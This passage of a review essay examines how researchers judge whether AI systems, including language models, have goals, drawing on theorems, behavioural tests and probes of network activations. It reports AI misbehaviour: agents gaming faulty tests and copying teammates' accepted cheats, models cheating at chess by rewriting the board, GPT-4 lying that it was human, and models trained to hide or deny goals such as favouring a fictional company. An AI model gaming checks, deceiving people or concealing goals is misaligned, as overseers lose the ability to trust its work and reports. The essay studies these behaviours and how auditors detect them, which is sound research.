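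This looks like a promising way to separate goal-directed systems from reactive ones, and it applies to frozen policies, but it sorts systems by what they must model rather than by whether they have goals of their own. Someone else supplies the goals, and the theorem doesn't cover a network with a single fixed goal, even if the network plans far ahead. Richens and colleagues add that a policy can contain a model without the agent using it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the theorem's conditions without planning.

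*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below a half, and to worlds that the agent sees only in part. It also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Oddly, an agent in a partly hidden world can do as well as possible on the goals in the proof by knowing only which bet is more likely to win and moving at random after its first action. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

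The theorem assumes that probabilities never change, so it does not cover the reversal test. According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt, agents that can adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned a model of what causes what. Pursuing many goals in an unchanging world requires less knowledge. A frozen policy can therefore contain an accurate model of the red and blue buttons as they were before the swap and still press the wrong one for 50 rounds afterward.

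## What behaviour can show about an AI system's goals

A planner with an outdated model pressed the wrong button for 50 rounds, and someone who saw only those rounds might well conclude that it wasn't trying to get the cheese. Failure is weak evidence that a system lacks a goal, because the system may lack the ability to achieve it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Success is just as hard to interpret, because a network may reach a door out of habit, and a language model trained on human writing may write what a person with a goal would write because it is imitating such people. An experimenter therefore has to measure ability separately, or find a situation in which pursuing a goal, following a habit and imitating someone lead to different behaviour.

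### Measuring ability first

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They object that earlier measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, largely track how well a system performs. Their own score compares a model's result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

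score = (actual result − random result)/(best result its abilities allow − random result).

A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it fully uses its abilities, however poor they are.

In the tasks, the model types commands to stack imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. In the simplest task, it has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It isn't told their heights but can measure them any number of times. A reading is typically wrong by about 10 per cent, and averaging four readings halves the error.

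To find out how well a model can measure, the experimenters ask it only for the height of one block. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose two blocks picked at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the two tallest make one of 17. If the simulated builder's towers average 16.8 centimetres and the model's average 16.2, the builder beats random choice by 1.8 centimetres and the model beats it by 1.2. The model's score is therefore 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

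| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, calculating their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
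| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

In the last two tasks, each command had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the model.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks, running each task and subtask 30 times. Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, which is more than the height of any possible block.

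Long transcripts can make language models less accurate, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, which suggests that length was not the main problem. Greater ability also did not always mean a higher score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the others when they had to both plan and build, which lowered their scores.

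Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built better two-block towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, they report, its results stayed far below what its abilities allowed. This is puzzling, because they also report that the model's shortfall without either prompt was too small to be certain of.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, so the score probably reflects something fairly stable about each model. A low score may not mean that a model lacks goals, because the score measures only how well it pursues the goal in the prompt, and developers also train models to be brief and to finish promptly. A model that strongly pursued brevity would measure each block once and get a low score. The method also assumes that models try hard on the subtasks. A model that held back on those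 too would seem less able than it is, and its score would be too high.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had put in a prompt. They gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made the models choose one from each pair. They asked each question in both orders. Then they gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, so that

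probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a utility 1 point higher than y and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

Such utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models'. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

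Their most startling result is that GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure comes from fitted curves of the form

utility of saving N lives = a ln N + b,

where a describes how much the number of lives matters and b depends on the country. If two countries have the same a and their b values differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is exp(0.23/a). That gives 10 when a is 0.1, but only about 3 when a is 0.2. A model that takes little notice of the numbers can therefore seem to value some lives at many times others, even if its preference between the countries is mild.

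Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal anything stable. *Style over Story* (2025), which measures language models' preferences about stories, cites evidence that small changes in phrasing or option order can substantially alter a model's answers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looks for this effect by describing the same medical programme in different ways. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked whether the cultural values found in surveys of language models come from the models or from the survey design, and judged the surveys unreliable.

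These findings don't necessarily contradict Mazeika and colleagues. Suppose a model always chooses its favourite option when that option comes first in the question, but only 60 per cent of the time when it comes second. Across both orders, the model chooses its favourite 80 per cent of the time on average, and its ranking can look orderly. The ranking describes the average well, but predicting a single choice also requires knowing how the question will be worded.

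A ranking also doesn't show that a model will act to get what it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with a method similar to outcome devaluation in rats. It first repeated the preference questions with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high for half the entries and low for the rest.

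Judges who could not see the promises preferred the entries written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with entries written without one. If having a goal requires a system to act because of what its actions bring about, the stated preferences were not working as goals here.

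I find this fairly convincing, with one reservation. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives, so the models may have had little reason to try less hard. Quality did fall when the sponsor's cause was harmful, and those entries won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries written for no cause. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop may have been a trained reaction to certain words.

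### Wrong goals or noise

A system that competently pursues a wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to sort the errors of language models. They had each model attempt the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees always holds the room at 18. Its bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error is 4. Another thermostat with the same setting holds the room at 18 on half the days and at 22 on the rest. Its bias is 0 and its variance is 4, so its error is also 4. Only the first thermostat seems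 to have the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. This could be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were about as accurate as the short ones but much less consistent.

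Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but somewhat less consistent on the hardest. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests that greater size improved the networks' ability to identify the target more than their reliability in reaching it.

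Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent can't average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

Their evidence is good for the tasks they chose, which all had a known target and, in their view, sound scoring. They accept that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias, or consistent error, could come to dominate as models improve. The network that ran past the coin in CoinRun made mostly consistent errors.

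Neither consistent error nor noise reliably indicates whether a system is pursuing a goal. A model that always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia is consistently wrong without pursuing anything. An agent that pursued a forbidden goal only when it judged nobody was watching would misbehave in some runs but not others, so part of its error would count as noise.

### A limit on prediction

Repeating a test can separate noise from a consistent tendency, but it can't show what an agent will do once its circumstances change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove limits on such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their assumptions favour the observer: the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and the agent has learned exactly what its actions do in the training environment.

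Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A helps 40 per cent of patients and B helps 60 per cent, so the AI chooses B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40 per cent of patients had that level naturally. B helped all of them, and A helped half. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond with their blood pressure fixed at that level.

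| | A helps | B helps |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, if nobody else responds to B but everyone else responds to A | 80% | 40% |
| Patients on the second drug, if everyone else responds to B but nobody else responds to A | 20% | 100% |

Both possibilities fit everything the AI has seen. It may believe either, or something in between, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

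The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. Let q be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure. B then helps at least q of all patients, and A helps at most q/2 + (1 − q), so the observer can rule out A only if q is above two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows that something about the patients has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much training data there is.

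Unlike in the corridor example, the observer knows the goal but still can't predict the choice, because they don't know what the AI believes about the new situation. If the goal is hidden too, the observer can learn nothing about the choice from past behaviour unless they assume some link between the hidden goal and the visible one. The most useful remedy is to vary the environment. Bellot and colleagues show that predictions become more precise when the observer knows that an agent understands several environments, so a few tests in changed conditions may be more useful than thousands in the old ones.

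### The lesson from talking apes

Researchers who look for hidden goals may also find them too easily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers recorded such events without working out how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language, then analysed the recordings systematically. He found that Nim's longest "sentence", at 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange. He also found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as the owner of the horse Clever Hans had unknowingly signalled when to stop tapping out the answer to a sum.

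Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming: anecdotes, missing controls, vague theories and words such as "pretend" used loosely. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and falsely told him it was human. But a researcher had suggested the website and operated the browser. In another study, models cheated at chess by rewriting the board, which o3 attempted in 74 per cent of games. That evidence is strong, but the study's definition of cheating also included unexpected moves, which might have been bad ones.

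They also propose a simple control for experiments in which a model has conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to let itself be shut down. The experimenter sets up the same conflict with a harmless subject, for instance by telling the model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much, its behaviour in the shutdown experiment may have nothing to do with survival.

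They anticipate several replies. One is that anecdotes are enough when the worst case is a catastrophe, since a single example proves that something can happen. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repeated observation will show which. Another is that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. They answer that the importance of a conclusion should not affect how we assess the evidence for it. I agree, though an easy precaution can still be worth taking on weak evidence.

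A third reply is that AI improves so quickly that results may be out of date by the time every control has been run. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes doesn't hold here, and that early publication is sometimes right. They also distinguish capability from propensity. In their view, a model that deceives when told to is less worrying than one that forms harmful aims by itself, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. That reasoning applies to risks from the model's own aims, but it offers little reassurance if the person giving the instructions means harm.

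### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides many of the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. In 17 preregistered experiments, agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents that cheated usually wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

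Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

The 94 per cent figure could reflect either a goal or imitation, because an accepted cheat shows an agent both how to cheat and that cheating works. With no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When agents did see a teammate's accepted cheat, adding a note that an audit had later reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, although the code shown was the same. Both results suggest that the agents were trying to get their work accepted.

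But 68 per cent of the agents still followed an example that had ended badly, which looks more like imitation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Even this isn't conclusive, because a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the visible test, which honest code was certain to fail.

Vaid favours a third explanation, that agents treat acceptance as permission. Many of them cited it in their written reasoning, though such reasoning can leave out the real causes of a model's behaviour.

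The cheating also carried over to new tasks. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though its record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. They couldn't have copied the old code, because the new problem needed a different answer. But the first problem was still in the conversation, and a language model tends to continue a conversation the way it began. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. So the carry-over seems to have come mostly from the conversation rather than from a lasting goal of the model. In networks of 256 agents where no work was labelled "accepted", cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

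These experiments mostly varied what had happened to a teammate's cheat. A more decisive control would still show the agent a teammate's accepted cheat, but vary what will happen to the agent's own code on the next problem.

| Change on the next problem | If the agent wants acceptance | If it treats acceptance as permission | If it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests will reject any cheat | Stops | Probably stops | Continues |
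| Cheats will still pass, but the project lead repeats the ban | Continues | Stops | Continues |

A further control could replace the cheat in a teammate's accepted code with a harmless quirk, such as naming every variable after a bird. If agents copied the quirk and carried it to the next problem as readily as they did the cheat, imitation would be enough to explain both. The answer may also differ between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test every time instead of cheating.

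## What can be read from inside a network

Vaid's agents could have written the same code whether they were pursuing acceptance or copying a teammate. Researchers therefore also examine a network's activations while it works to look for the goal itself, but they must first decide what would count as finding one.

A network may contain information about a goal, such as the position of a door, without using it. In the same way, a thermometer stuck to the cover of a thermostat shows the room's temperature accurately, but no other part uses it, so moving its needle doesn't change the temperature the room settles at, as turning the dial would. The information alone is also weak evidence of what the network is pursuing, since a network that avoided doors would need it too. A plan, meaning a sequence of future moves, is more specific. To show that behaviour depends on the information or the plan,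 researchers have to change it and see whether the network acts differently.

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. More powerful probes are themselves small neural networks. They can find information in more complicated forms, but they can also compute things that the larger network never did.

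### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal and colleagues, applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one step at a time to reach a goal square by the shortest route. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes.

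The model chose a best move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which is evidence against a habit such as "go right". When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the experimenters removed the door, it still collected the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Their prompt may have contributed, because it still stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open a door. Something besides the stated goal therefore influenced the model, but it was not necessarily a goal of collecting keys.

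The researchers then recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They trained probes to tell whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe with 1,024 hidden units classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It tended to mark several squares around the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids. It was worse at identifying walls.

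The probe never saw the text of the grid, so rough information about the goal's position must have reached the activations it read. The 70 per cent is less informative, because the study gives no score for a probe without activations. The sample grids in the prompt have walls all round the edge. If the test grids did too, 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid were edge walls that a probe could learn from the coordinates alone.

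On grids of that size, a linear probe scored 39 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the more powerful one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores its map in a non-linear form. The gap could also mean that the more powerful probe worked out part of the map itself. The linear probe was also limited because it received a square's coordinates as two extra numbers. In any one grid, it had to mark each type of square as a single patch with straight sides, so it could not have reproduced scattered walls however the model stored them.

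On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe recovered, so the model may have been heading competently for the wrong square. Some of these matches could also be due to chance. On an open floor, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so about half of all moves would be right even on a map with the goal in a random place. The figure for nearly open grids was well above that, at 88.4 per cent. In full mazes, where chance would be nearer a quarter, it was only 37.4 per cent. The study doesn't include a fairer comparison, which would use maps with the true positions shifted at random by as much as the probe's typical error.

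The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (86.9 per cent against 82.5 per cent). If the model had been acting on the decoded map, that map should have been the better predictor. Arghal and colleagues attribute this result to choosing a single square for each blurred position. The fit improved when they allowed several likely positions, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as right whatever the model is doing.

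They looked for plans with another probe, which predicted up to ten moves at once. Just before the model gave its answer, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The model had finished reasoning by then and had usually settled on a move, so about a third of the time the probe missed a decision that the model had probably already made. A probe's failure to find information is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

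Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of runs. Guessing each move separately would succeed in only 0.1 per cent, but paths tend to run straight. If a path continues in the same direction 70 per cent of the time, someone who guesses one direction and repeats it will get five moves right with probability

0.25 × 0.7⁴ = 0.06,

or 6 per cent. The evidence for a plan several moves long is therefore slight.

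To test whether behaviour depended on any of this, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They paired grids that had the agent or the goal in different places, so that the right moves differed. In 456 attempts, copying the activations of a single layer never changed the model's move. Copying those of every layer did, but only at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Patching at the grid text is much like giving the model a different grid, and patching just before the answer is much like giving it a different answer. Neither result shows that the model uses the map that the probe recovered. The model didn't need that map, because it could look back at the grid in the prompt.

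### Plans in Sokoban

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that sufficiently general agents contain a model of their world, but finding a plan that an agent follows requires experiments. The clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a recurrent network that had learned the game from reward. It has no built-in planning procedure, yet networks of this design solve more levels if they have to wait a few steps before moving. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for each square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers in one layer, which way the network would next push a box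 off that square, if at all. There are five possible answers, so each probe has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, whereas the map probe for GPT-OSS-20B had at least 2.9 million. Probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate while the network waited.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for the direction they wanted to the activations for the first square of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, for each layer they edited.

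| Route edited | Patterns from the probe | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is stronger evidence than any probe's score. If the probe had computed the plan itself, or had detected information that the network didn't use, its patterns should have had no more effect than random ones. The researchers also marked only the first square of the long route, and the network completed the rest.

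Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee such an effect. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained several probes on a network of the same design and edited it in difficult levels. The F1 score in the table reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the move as intended |
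|---|---|---|
| Which way a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which way the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

Edits to a box's direction often failed when they would have trapped the box. When the researchers stopped editing a poor plan into the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This is the persistence that Nagel and his successors looked for, and it appears inside the network as well as in its behaviour.

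A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), studied the network without using probes. It found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, store parts of routes. Clearing the memory of those channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while clearing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the one with the stronger signal suppresses the other.

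Training penalised the network 0.1 points per step, but the channels don't represent the length of a route. The network generally takes short routes because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that does its own searching, although its learned values differ harmlessly from the reward. The 2024 paper had found no sign, with low confidence, that the network compares the values of several plans before choosing. So a frozen policy can form a plan and act on it, but whether this one searches in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on whether competition between half-built routes counts. The tendency of routes to end at targets lies in the network's weights, and neither paper describes a separate setting for changing the network's goal, like the thermostat's dial.

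### Sub-goals in a language model

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion weights, compared with about 1.3 million in the Sokoban network. They looked for an internal state that comes before the action, allows different means, and lasts until the action is complete. The prompt listed two to four jobs, such as checking a list for palindromes, and the model wrote code for each in turn.

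Attention heads are the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier in the text. The researchers recorded the output of 122 heads just before the model started a coding task, then added it to a run in another programming language. In up to 96 per cent of cases, the model then wrote code in the new language for at least part of the original task. Because the same task needs different code in each language, the heads must have carried information about what to do, not just the next few words.

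Sen Sharma and colleagues also stopped most of the other heads in the upper layers from reading the description of the job, and the model could still generally do the job. It could also do it when they blocked the 122 heads instead. Performance fell severely only when they blocked a larger set of 250. The model evidently has more than one way of getting the information to where it is needed. This is another reason not to conclude too much from the 456 failed patches in GPT-OSS-20B, since changing one copy of the information may have no effect if the model can use another.

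Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code so far, and writes what is missing. It doesn't seem to store the sub-goal as it writes. When the researchers changed what the heads read from the instructions halfway through a job, the model switched to a different job. This process is close to negative feedback, with the setpoint in the prompt. However, models of this size did not reliably recover from unexpected obstacles, and every sub-goal in the experiment came from the user, while alignment researchers also need to find goals that nobody asked for.

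### A classifier for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness without specifying the goal. They compare two ways of producing a policy: choosing one at random, or choosing a reward at random and finding a policy that earns nearly as much of it as possible. A classifier estimates the probability p that a given policy came from the reward. If both sources are equally common, the policy's score is

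goal-directedness = p/(1 − p),

so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. In worlds with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed where it was. An agent whose goal was to stay put would presumably get a low score.

For language models, they used a looser version of the idea, in which goal-directed systems pursue sparse rewards, meaning ones that come rarely. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B on maths problems, scoring either every token (a word or part of one) in the answer or only one chosen at random. A classifier learned to use the copies' activations to tell which kind of training each had received. When tested on copies trained with a different set of problems, it ranked training scored on one token as the sparsest, followed by training scored on ten tokens and then on every token.

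The classifier had detected a trace of how the models were trained. It is doubtful that this trace has anything to do with goals, because a model can predict one random token of an answer without working towards a distant outcome. Scoring more tokens also gives a model more to learn from, so the classifier may have measured how much training had changed each model. Xu and Rivera present the results as preliminary.

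### Searching for planted objectives

Researchers can test their methods on a model that has deliberately been given a hidden objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

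Human teams can play such a game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The behaviours included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

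The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the target. Tools that read or altered activations helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. Sometimes a tool found the right evidence and the agent failed to use it. These results compare auditing methods, but they are only partly a comparison of ways to find goals, because some of the behaviours, such as getting more peppy as a conversation goes on, are closer to habits.

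Probes do better when the investigator already suspects a particular goal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They trained probes on a large collection of true and false statements, mostly unrelated to hidden goals. The same denial can be true of one model and false of another, so nobody can judge it from the words alone. For five of the eight models, a probe scored a random false denial higher than a random true one 90.4 to 99.7 per cent of the time.

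Looking inside added less than this suggests, because a measure based on the models' outputs did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probability it gave to admitting an untruthful answer with the probability it gave to denying one. The median across the eight models was 91.3 per cent for this measure and 90.8 per cent for the probe.

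One model steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with free users. When the model denied having this goal, the probe flagged 94 per cent of its denials to enterprise customers as lies, but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. Either way, an auditor who examined the model only in that setting would miss the goal it pursues with enterprise customers.

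### The case against looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a probe can find goals. One reason is that two systems, or one system at different times, might pursue the same goal, such as getting cheese, through quite different internal processes. Another is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that gets cheese by searching for something yellow need not represent cheese at all, much as the magnetic bacterium may not represent oxygen.

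To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into groups. A second classifier, given each network's raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned. A non-linear classifier also performed no better than chance.

Yet the information was probably there, since anyone could run a network on points from both tasks and see which it sorted well. It can be hard to tell what a network does from its weights, because different weights can produce the same output. A network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same result as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1. Multiplying the weights together gives 6 in both cases, but a linear classifier can't do that because it only adds up weighted inputs.

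Probes of activations avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers usually train each probe on a single network, whose internal layout stays the same, and the probe reads what that network computes in a particular situation. The Sokoban experiments show that this can work. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and mechanisms in four other, separately trained networks of the same design. Sorting points also involves no outcome to bring about, so failing to recognise that task is weak evidence about whether goals can be recognised.

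The argument about many forms is stronger against a general detector such as Xu and Rivera's. Their classifier worked on new copies of a model, but all the copies started from the same Llama network. Training a probe for a particular goal also requires labelled examples, which researchers can't produce for a goal they don't suspect.

The mouse example is a weaker objection if the purpose is to predict behaviour. A probe that found "yellow" would be more useful than one that found "cheese", because this mouse will also run towards a lemon. Qwen's coding sub-goals illustrate the objection better. The prompt partly directs the model, so someone who examined only its weights would not find the sub-goals.

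Rajcic and Søgaard also cite recordings from mice whose brain activity tracked their progress through a task. They argue that an animal can reach a goal by tracking its progress, without representing the goal itself. A search for a representation of the goal would then find nothing, even in an animal that reliably reaches it. Researchers could instead look for the record of progress and test it as Bush and colleagues tested plans, by changing it and seeing whether the system skips or repeats a step.
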